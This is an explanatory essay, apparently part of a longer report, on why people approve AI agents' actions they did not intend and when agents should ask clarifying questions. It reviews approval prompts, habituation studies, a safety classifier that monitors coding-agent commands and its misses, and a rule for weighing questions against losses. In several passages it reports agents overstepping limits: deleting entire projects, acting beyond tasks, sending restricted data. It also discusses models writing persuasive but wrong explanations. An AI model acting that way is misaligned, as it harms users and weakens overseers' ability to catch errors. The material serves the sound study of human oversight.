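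### Translation between human languages

People can use back-translation when they have to approve a text in a language they can't read. A second program translates the text back into English, and they compare the result with the original. A doctor might do this with a patient's discharge instructions in Chinese, or a utility manager with an outage notice in Spanish.

Translating the text back into English should reveal many changes in meaning. If the Spanish notice gives the wrong date or leaves out the condition about the repair, an accurate translation back into English will have the same error. The doctor could find a wrong dose or a missing "not" in the same way.

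Errors are harder to catch when a word has two meanings. Suppose "power" refers to the electricity supply, but the first program translates it as *poder*, the power of a government. The second program could correctly translate *poder* back as "power", and the English would look perfect. A good translation program is unlikely to make this mistake, but other ambiguous words can hide errors in the same way. The paraphrase of the manager's request similarly failed because it repeated "Tuesday" without showing which Tuesday the agent had chosen.

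A good translation can also look wrong when it is translated back into English. *Se cortará la luz* is an ordinary way to tell Spanish speakers that the power will go off, but it literally means "the light will be cut". A manager who saw that might reject a correct notice. The second program can also make mistakes, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the notice is wrong, but it is a reason to ask someone who reads Spanish.

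### When the explanation is persuasive and wrong

A restatement can do harm if a language model writes it incorrectly. The model that misread the request usually has the whole conversation, so it may describe what the manager wanted instead of what the command does. It could write "I'm texting the customers on the Northside line" above a query that selects a postal district. The clear, confident wording would then give the manager a reason to approve the wrong list.

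A model might also describe the command accurately but add a justification, such as "I chose 10 March to give customers a week's notice." The date is still visible, but the reason makes it look sensible, so a busy manager may accept it. The database experiments above didn't test whether people approve more misreadings when a model explains them persuasively. But the basket experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows that a model can repeat a description in full and still choose the wrong object.

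One response is to have an ordinary program write the restatement by fixed rules, as SQLucid does. It splits the SQL query into clauses and uses SQL's grammar to translate each one into English, so the same query always produces the same explanation. Because the rules use only the query and not the request, they can't repeat the manager's phrase in place of the field the query searches, and they don't add reasons.

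Eyal and colleagues used rules to turn each query into steps and GPT-3.5 to put the steps into English. A program then checked that the English had the right number of steps and named the right tables, and 1,007 of 1,034 explanations passed. This check would catch an omitted step, but it could easily miss "before" written in place of "after".

Fixed rules guard well against false descriptions, but they work only if the agent's commands have a regular form. SQL commands do, and so would those of a messaging tool with set fields for recipients and times. An agent that clicks through a website is harder to describe by rule, because a record of which buttons it pressed may not show what they do. A notice needs no restatement, since the manager can read the exact words customers will receive.

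Accurate descriptions can also be obscure. If the customer database identifies lines by number, the rules might produce "Keep the records where line is 17", and the manager would have to know which line that is. A language model could supply the name, but it might supply the wrong one. The program could more safely look up the name in the utility's own list.

Even when the rules work as intended, users still have to notice the mistake. SQLucid's users had accurate explanations of every query, but 15% of the answers they finished were wrong. Their corrections could also be misinterpreted, because a model interprets each edited step before the tool changes the query. In tests, that model's output exactly matched the expected SQL 90.6% of the time, so users who correct a step also need to read the new explanation.

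## Why do people approve actions they did not intend?

Many agents describe their commands poorly or not at all. They stop before an action and show an approval prompt, which often contains little more than the command. When the utility's agent is ready to send the outage notice, the manager might see this line above three buttons marked "Yes", "No" and "Always allow":

`send_sms --to "district:Northside" --template outage_07 --at now`

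The line is accurate, and someone who knows the messaging tool could find two misreadings in it. But it doesn't show that the command will send a particular text to 4,100 phones. It also doesn't show the request, so the manager has to remember writing "unless tonight's repair works" to see that "now" is wrong.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial systems, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some products preview the changes to a file or outline a whole plan, but they seldom do the same for individual commands.

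Programmers can struggle with such prompts too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The approval prompt was for a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message in case it didn't, made the replacement, and searched the file for both words. A short, routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as opaque, because approving it runs whatever `setup.py` contains.

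Sometimes a user can read a command and still see nothing wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

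### Habituation

People pay less attention to a signal after encountering it many times without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*. Security researchers have studied this in browser warnings and consent requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Vance and colleagues, who used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to show that people tune out repeated security warnings. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people tended to accept consent requests that looked like familiar boilerplate. They also cite a large study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt, who found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

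People get into the habit of approving prompts because the prompts look alike and nearly always concern something harmless. Refusing also interrupts the work and creates a problem to sort out. Someone who has approved 49 safe commands has good reason to expect the 50th to be safe. Air traffic controllers come to expect correct read-backs in the same way, but read-backs are in words they use all day, whereas an approval prompt may use words the person doesn't know.

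### What users of a coding agent approve

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026.

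Users could approve 97% of proposed commands and still be checking carefully, if 97% of the commands were right. But the gap between prompts and plans suggests that people object more readily when they can see how the agent has interpreted the request. A plan describes the whole job, so a developer can compare it with what they meant, whereas a command shows only one step. The comparison between prompts and plans is loose, because a plan contains more decisions to disagree with, and some users may reject a sound plan to improve it. Neither figure measures how often people catch misreadings, since nobody knows how many of the prompts or plans contained them.

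Many users also turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts off.

### The planted command

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it never ran anything dangerous.

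The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's *classifier*, a model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers are calculated by subtraction.

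| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester, the classifier or both stopped 943 commands. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have helped more if they had caught what the classifier missed, but they stopped only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

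This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the classifier in use. They might check each prompt more carefully if they saw only two or three a day, or less carefully because they assumed the classifier had already checked it.

Anthropic published the results to support making its classifier the default for most individual and team users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't harm anything they cared about. Part of the decline during a session may also have come from people who click quickly making up more of the later data, because they get through 50 prompts sooner.

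A misread request also differs from the planted command, which a tester could recognise as dangerous without knowing what anyone had asked for. A command to text customers about the wrong Tuesday is ordinary, and it is wrong only because the manager asked for a different Tuesday. The manager knows which Tuesday was meant, but has less reason to stop and think about an ordinary command. Neither 13.6% nor 89% can therefore be used as a catch rate for misreadings.

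Anthropic had a model review real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, grading how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users generally chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

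### When agents damage files

When approval fails, agents can damage, delete or leak files. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public complaints, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that had done this or had flaws that would let them. They excluded cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled 100 complaints by hand to develop their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

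In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In 50, it went beyond the task. One agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. Many of these cases look like misreadings, though an agent can also knowingly go beyond its task.

Failures of user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the approval prompt had too little information for the user to judge the action, and a few involved both. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to approve everything automatically. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

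These counts can't show how often approval prompts work, because users have nothing to complain about when a prompt stops a harmful action. Like the developers' logged complaints, they also over-represent damage that people notice. In reports that made the timing clear, 83% of users noticed the harm at once. Where the outcome was known, 40% of users could not recover everything they had lost.

### How developers say they decide

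Two studies from late 2026 asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August, then used the interviews to write a survey that 115 people completed. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Some look only at one part of a request, such as the file name.

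People check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 77% said they check more carefully when an agent requests permission to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. Familiarity makes people less careful, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another said they often approve without much thought because they are rushing to finish something.

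Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a settled preference. An agent might learn from a tired developer's clicks that it may delete files, even though the developer never decided that. They also found that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user did not intend. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too.

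Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asking how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Depending on the type, between 21% and 36% did so often or very often. The lowest figure was for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and the highest was for using the internet or outside services. 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review.

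Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the gap could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspect code changes line by line were more careful about four of the seven types of action, perhaps because a list of changes gives them something definite to check.

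Respondents' most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% named a risky or destructive command. More than half said they watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers may pay less attention to the prompts because they catch many misreadings by watching the work. The utility manager would not have a chance to interrupt.

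Both studies relied on volunteers' self-reports. Wu and colleagues discarded most of their 583 submissions, many of which were duplicates or completed suspiciously fast. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review is often sensible, so these percentages measure habits rather than mistakes.

### Fewer and better prompts

One response is to improve the prompt that asks for approval. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide whether to approve 12 actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The third and fourth kinds gave the same facts, but the fourth connected them to state the consequence plainly, for example that the attachment contained material from raw invoice rows.

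| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the original request and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

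Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first version of the prompt to the last, though there were a few more false rejections. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from stating the consequence could be chance, since only 20 people saw each version. That gain also disappeared when the violation depended on a link between several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the last two versions.

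The volunteers had more reason to look closely than most users do, because half the actions were unsafe. Fuller prompts are only practical if there are fewer of them, because they took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly 28 minutes, and a busy developer would probably soon go back to clicking "Yes".

However, people don't necessarily read prompts more closely when there are fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The assistant asked one group about every action. For a second group, a model let eight routine actions through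 and left the other ten for participants to decide. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

People who saw all 18 prompts approved 40.3% of the excessive actions. Those who saw only ten approved 46.1%, so seeing fewer prompts did not visibly make people more careful. People who set their own rules mostly chose "ask", saw an average of 10.9 prompts, and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

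The experiment took about 11 minutes, which is too short to cause much fatigue. Yan also added later recruits only to the group with its own rules, so assignment to that group was not fully random. People may also have welcomed some of the extra actions. Among those who approved actions individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

Zhong and colleagues propose replacing many prompts about commands with one review of their effects. Their system holds an agent's file changes in a separate area, where the user can see which files the agent has added, altered or deleted before accepting anything. On 112 routine tasks, agents using the system succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. The system still prompts the user before an agent reads a secret file, because nobody can undo that. Nobody can undo sending a text message either, so the utility could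 hold the notice in a queue, but the manager would have to check it before release.

### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

The other response is to let software answer most of the prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. The classifier therefore assesses each command alongside the user's request, which a person looking at a one-line prompt doesn't have in front of them.

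This lets the classifier stop some misreadings. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. The classifier should block both actions, because the user never specified those targets.

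When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code, which is much the same misreading as the agent's.

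These results date from March 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since, but even a better classifier would still have some of the same limits. At the utility, it could notice that the manager wrote "unless tonight's repair works" and that the agent was about to send the notice at once. But it couldn't tell which Tuesday the manager meant because, like a program that checks a back-translation, it has only the manager's words. It also couldn't check whether the list included the right streets, because it doesn't see the results of the agent's searches.

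The case for using a classifier to catch obviously dangerous commands is strong, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in the result, because people stop only one in seven of them and tire within the hour. For misreadings, the evidence favours prompts that show both the request and the consequence to someone who knows what the request meant. An organisation can use both, with software handling routine commands and people seeing only the few actions that justify an interruption. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

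### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Organisations often describe a person who approves an agent's actions as the "human in the loop". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this job wears down the abilities it depends on. Users have to pursue their own goal while following a long stream of steps that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. They stop paying close attention, and they lose practice in the work because the agent does it. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as it does more of the work.

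Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later misreadings harder to notice. This could happen without anyone intending it if a company treats approval as a sign of success.

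Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. To the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results, they reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. To the objection that better tools will solve the problem, they reply that tools are necessary, but that explanations can create misplaced trust and no screen design cures the fatigue of a long session. To the objection that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, they reply that training on people's preferences can't be relied on to produce such models if the people giving those preferences have stopped checking.

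The experiments support parts of this argument. The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about attention, but it happened within single sessions, and a break might have reversed it. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. It includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from approving an agent's commands. The feedback loop remains a hypothesis. Hossain and colleagues found that a fuller prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half, at least over 12 decisions, which supports the objection about tools more than Mitchell and colleagues allow.

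A loss of skill would also make some misreadings harder to catch than others. The manager will always know which Tuesday they meant, however many notices the agent has sent. But a manager who used to choose the recipients from a map of the network, and has spent the past two years approving the agent's lists instead, may no longer remember which streets outside the district the Northside line supplies.

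## When should the system ask before acting?

An agent should ask a clarifying question only when it may have misread the request and the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. The agent can be more selective with these questions than with approval prompts, which appear whenever it reaches a certain kind of action, however clear the request was.

### A rule for asking

Four quantities decide whether a question is worthwhile:

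- p, the chance that the agent's leading interpretation is wrong
- L, the loss from acting on a wrong interpretation
- q, the chance that a question brings out the error if there is one
- c, the cost of asking, which is mostly the person's time

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, it pays c every time, and a share 1 − q of the errors still gets through. The expected cost is then c + p × (1 − q) × L. Asking is cheaper when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

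> Ask when p × q × L is greater than c.

Suppose there is a 3% chance that the agent has misread the power-cut request, and a wrong notice would cost the utility $20,000 in phone calls, complaints and compensation. A question would expose 60% of misreadings and take $5 of the manager's time. The expected saving from asking, p × q × L, is 0.03 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $360, which is far more than $5. Asking therefore reduces the total expected cost from $600 to $245. These figures are invented, but the margin is so wide that asking could still be worthwhile even if they were badly wrong.

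Now suppose the manager asks for a list of last month's biggest outages, for their own use. "Biggest" could mean the longest or the ones that affected the most customers, so the chance of a misreading might be 20%. But a wrong list costs only about $4 of the manager's time, because they can see how it is sorted and ask again. p × q × L is 48 cents, so the agent should produce the list without asking.

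With q at 0.6 and c at $5, the size of the possible loss determines how much doubt justifies a question:

| Loss from a misreading | Ask when the chance of a misreading exceeds |
|---|---|
| $5 | Never worth asking |
| $50 | 17% |
| $500 | 1.7% |
| $20,000 | 0.04% |

The rule leaves out false rejections, which a badly worded question can cause. If these happened 2% of the time and also cost $20,000 each, they would add $388 to the expected cost of asking, more than the $355 that the question saves. Most false rejections probably cost less, since many only delay the work, but asking a confusing question can still do more harm than not asking.

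### Earlier versions of the rule

Researchers at Microsoft worked out the general approach long before language models. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then chose between doing nothing, asking, and opening the calendar. Each option had one value if the user wanted help and another if they didn't. The program weighted the two values by their probabilities and chose the option with the highest total:

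> expected value of acting = P(wanted) × value if wanted + P(not wanted) × value if not wanted

As the probability rises, the best choice changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting. The second threshold corresponds to the rule for the power-cut request, under which the agent should act without asking only if its confidence exceeds 1 − c ÷ (q × L), which is 99.96% for the notice.

Horvitz pointed out that the thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. The utility's agent could similarly write the notice, leave it unscheduled and send the manager a question to answer any time before the repair crew reports.

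Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied the same reasoning to spoken conversation. They noted that people seem to weigh the trouble of asking for clarification now against the trouble of sorting out a misunderstanding later. One of their two prototypes acted as a receptionist at Microsoft's offices. If it had probably misheard a visitor, it asked them to repeat themselves. If it had heard the words but was unsure what the visitor wanted, it could ask them to confirm its best guess.

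### Why frequent questions become less useful

Paek and Horvitz's other prototype, which controlled presentation slides, shows one way q can fall. In their example, a user keeps rejecting the action the program proposes. At first, the program's option with the highest expected value is to ask the user to confirm its best guess. After the third turn, it should stop guessing and look for the cause of the trouble, because its repeated failures suggest that another guess would also be wrong.

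Questions can also lose value because people stop reading them carefully, as they do with approval prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell by about 70% over a long session. If q fell by the same percentage, from 0.6 to about 0.18, the question about the power cut would be worth about $106 instead of $360. The agent should still ask it, but the earlier questions would have cost the utility about $254 in addition to the manager's time.

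If one needless question lowers q for the power-cut question from 0.60 to 0.59, the expected loss rises by $6, which is more than the $5 it costs to answer. A designer should therefore count the effect on later questions as part of c. Clarifying questions may wear people out more slowly than approval prompts, since nobody can answer "Now, or after the repair?" with a reflexive "yes". But that is a guess, and the figures from Anthropic's testers are only an illustration.

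### Estimating the chance of a misreading

The simplest way to estimate p is to have the model state its confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that gives one or more uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 with every action. These scores take little computation, and a designer can set a threshold for asking. But the model that produces the score may have misread the request. If it missed the possibility that "Tuesday" means tomorrow, the score won't reflect that ambiguity.

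A second method is to have the model interpret the same request many times, with some randomness, and compare the results. Suppose the utility's agent does this 20 times, and 13 of the resulting commands use tomorrow's date while seven use next week's. A rough estimate of p for the leading interpretation is then seven in 20, or 35%. Comparing commands is better than comparing restatements, because restatements of the same plan can be worded differently, and two different plans can be restated in the same words.

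Twenty samples can easily miss a less common interpretation. If the model chooses a different interpretation 3% of the time, there is a 54% chance that all 20 samples will agree. More samples would make this less likely, but they wouldn't reveal an error that the model makes every time, so agreement doesn't show that the model is right.

The third method is to check whether a new request conflicts with something the person said earlier. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a trip with his wife and children, then adds a dinner with wine pairings and a late-night jazz show. He may have forgotten the children or decided to leave them with a babysitter, so the model should ask.

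In a small test of such cases, 16 models mentioned the conflict in 20% of their replies on average, and the best model did so in 32%. When told to classify the latest message as compatible, a deliberate change or an unacknowledged conflict, the models identified 25% of the conflicts on average, and the best identified 53%. The models often labelled the conflicts they missed as ordinary conversation. After training on 2,487 examples, a small model did better on the full benchmark than larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.8.

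At the utility, a conflict check might find last week's rule against texting customers with medical equipment, if the rule is still in the text the model receives. It would not find the wrong Tuesday, because nothing the manager said earlier conflicts with that date.

All three methods can fail together. Suppose the customer database has a field called "district" with "Northside" as one of its values, and no field with an obvious name for the power line. The model selects the district, reports 97% confidence and makes the same choice in all 20 samples, and no earlier instruction contradicts it. None of the methods gives the system much reason to ask, yet the notice will go to the wrong people. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models given an incomplete question often commit to one interpretation and give a confidently wrong answer.

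Stronger models should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they will still make some. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that no model, however capable, can supply information that the user never gave. If a manager prefers to have customers texted in the morning but hasn't said so, even a sensible guess by the agent can be wrong.

The possible loss from misreading the power-cut notice is so large that, under the rule, the agent could skip the question only if the chance of a misreading were below about one in 2,400. None of the three methods comes close to showing that the chance is that low, so the utility should require a question before every mass text message, regardless of the model's stated confidence. Estimates of p are more useful for requests in the middle of the table, where a misreading would cost perhaps $50 or $500.

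### Asking the right question

A model that is confident in a misreading also tends to ask about something else. If the agent is confident about the wrong district, it may ask whether the notice should include the helpline number. The answer wouldn't correct the district, so q is close to zero for this error. The required question should therefore state the details that matter, such as how the agent chose the recipients, even when the model is confident about them.

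Models have trouble clarifying requests even when they detect that information is missing. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), they tend to ask generic, safe questions that reveal little. Li, Wu and Meng found that instructions alone didn't solve the problem, because models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information.

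Their remedy is to train models with two rewards. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. This comes close to rewarding a high q, because a question is rewarded only if its answer is useful. The second depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask.

### How often models ask

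In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that models ask too little. They took conversations in which a person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation to charity. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own reply. Its replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a plain acknowledgement. The English teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6% of its replies. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in the emotional support or donation conversations.

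Shaikh and colleagues attributed part of the gap to training models on which answers people prefer. That would make sense if raters prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question. However, GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

In a later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed real conversations with OpenAI's models on Bing Chat and WildChat. The models clarified something in 2% of their turns and users in 6%, which is the basis for the finding that models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. But in a third set of conversations, human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. The low rate alone therefore doesn't show that the models asked less than a human assistant would have.

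The stronger evidence is that when the models didn't ask, users often had to correct a misunderstanding or rephrase a request. Corrections made up 18% of users' turns with the models and 3% with human assistants, while rephrased requests made up 5% and 4%, although the tasks also differed. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. On WildChat, the chance that a user's message tried to repair a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and 30% if the user's previous message had also tried to repair one.

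More recent tests suggest that agents still ask too rarely. In *AM-Bench*, agents given incomplete task descriptions asked for information in about 9% to 11% of runs with most of the agent programs tested, and in 27% with one, NullClaw. The rate varied more between programs than between models, so an organisation may be able to change how often its agent asks without changing the model. *AM-Bench* estimates that answering the agents' questions would raise the completion rate by 15.4 percentage points when the goal is unclear. Answers would do much less to keep agents from breaking constraints, presumably because an agent seldom asks about a constraint it doesn't know exists.

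*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises two other benchmarks with similar results. In one, ten models asked too few questions, especially in longer conversations. In the other, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

Training can make an agent ask about vague instructions considerably more often. An agent trained by the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of them, and it decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases across vague and complete instructions. Agents using some other methods asked roughly as often but were much worse at telling the two kinds apart. A high rate of asking is not enough, since an agent that questioned every instruction would score 100% on the vague ones.

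Some agents don't ask about missing details but still let the person know that something was missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts responses to incomplete requests into those that ask, those that state an assumption and continue, and those that show no awareness that anything is missing. Stating an assumption is often the best choice for something like the list of outages, where the person can easily correct a wrong assumption afterwards.

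### Morae, which pauses for the user's choices

Few studies have tested whether an agent's questions help people get what they want. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) did, using an agent of the same name that operates websites for blind and partially sighted people. Peng and colleagues first had four such people use an ordinary agent for a week. That agent reported completing 484 tasks, but only 189 were correct. In 182 of the others, the user had left out a detail or several options fitted the request, and the agent chose for the user.

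In one case, a participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavours tied for the lowest price, and the agent put one in the basket without mentioning the others. In interviews, participants said they had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of such cases. The participants could not glance at the page, and the utility manager is in much the same position when an agent works out of sight.

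Morae looks for these choices at every step:

1. It identifies any actions it must take before it can judge the options, such as sorting products by price.
2. It writes questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers them from the page and its record of earlier steps.
3. If a choice is unclear and it has enough information to describe the options, it pauses and shows them in a short form. If it lacks that information, it looks further before it asks.
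4. Otherwise, it continues.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. To succeed on those, an agent had to stop at exactly the right step.

| Agent | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Share of needed pauses made | Share of pauses that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to pause if a choice was unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 18.6% | 60.0% |
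| Questions fixed at the first step | 32.3% | 25.0% | 40.8% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 69.8% | 59.7% |

Morae did better than Operator when the user had a choice to make and worse when there was none, so its overall success rate was only slightly higher (55.2% against 53.1%). About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early. The comparison favours Morae somewhat, because Peng and colleagues designed its instructions using other tasks from the same four people. Morae ran on GPT-4o, and a current model would probably do better both at the tasks and at judging when to pause.

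In a second study, ten blind or partially sighted people used Morae, Operator and the original agent for nine tasks on a shop's website and in Google's calendar and document editor. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the original agent. With Morae, they also made more choices that matched their preferences. All ten preferred Morae, even though it took an average of 129 seconds, compared with 87 for Operator. One participant wanted users to be able to set how often it paused, since people differ in how much they are willing to leave to an agent.

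### Acting above 80% confidence

A design from October 2026 asks less often and relies more on correction afterwards. *Say It or Grab It?* (Elahimanesh, Evangelista Belo and colleagues, 2026) presents ConverseMR, which lets people wearing a mixed-reality headset move virtual panels by speaking. A cook might ask for a recipe to follow them to the fridge. A language model turns each command into a structured interpretation and rates its own confidence. If that confidence is above 80%, the system makes the change and describes it aloud and in text. Otherwise, it asks a question first. The user can undo any change.

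In a study with 24 people, 89.6% of 988 spoken commands passed the confidence check and the rest needed clarification. Speech recognition transcribed only 49.1% of commands correctly, but the model recovered most of the meaning from context. Of its high-confidence interpretations, 96.0% matched what people had asked for.

That confidence score measures how well the interpretation fits the words people spoke, which may not fully express what they meant. One participant asked for a panel to follow them while they were moving. They expected it to start following at once and stay with them when they stood still, but the system made it follow only when they walked. This interpretation fitted the words, so a confidence score was unlikely to reveal the problem.

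Participants rated the time they spent correcting mistakes at 4.5 out of 7 when they could only speak, and at 3 when they moved panels by hand or with a menu. After 32.4% of the commands that produced a change, the next command replaced a setting the user had just chosen. Some of these replacements were corrections, but others came from people who changed their minds only after seeing the result. Participants gave the highest ratings to a version with both speech and manual control.

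Elahimanesh and colleagues did not compare the 80% threshold with others. Under the rule, if q is 0.6, acting at 80% confidence makes sense only when a mistake costs no more than about eight times as much as a question. That seems reasonable for a floating recipe, because the cook can see it in the wrong place and move it back. If a question costs $5, the threshold would suit mistakes that cost up to about $42, so it would not suit the power-cut notice.

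### Asking at the planning stage

Questions asked in the middle of a task interrupt whatever the person has turned to next. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, published in May 2026, proposes that the system look for ambiguities before the agent starts work and ask the user about them during planning. The system would also look for places where the request might give the agent more authority than the user intended.

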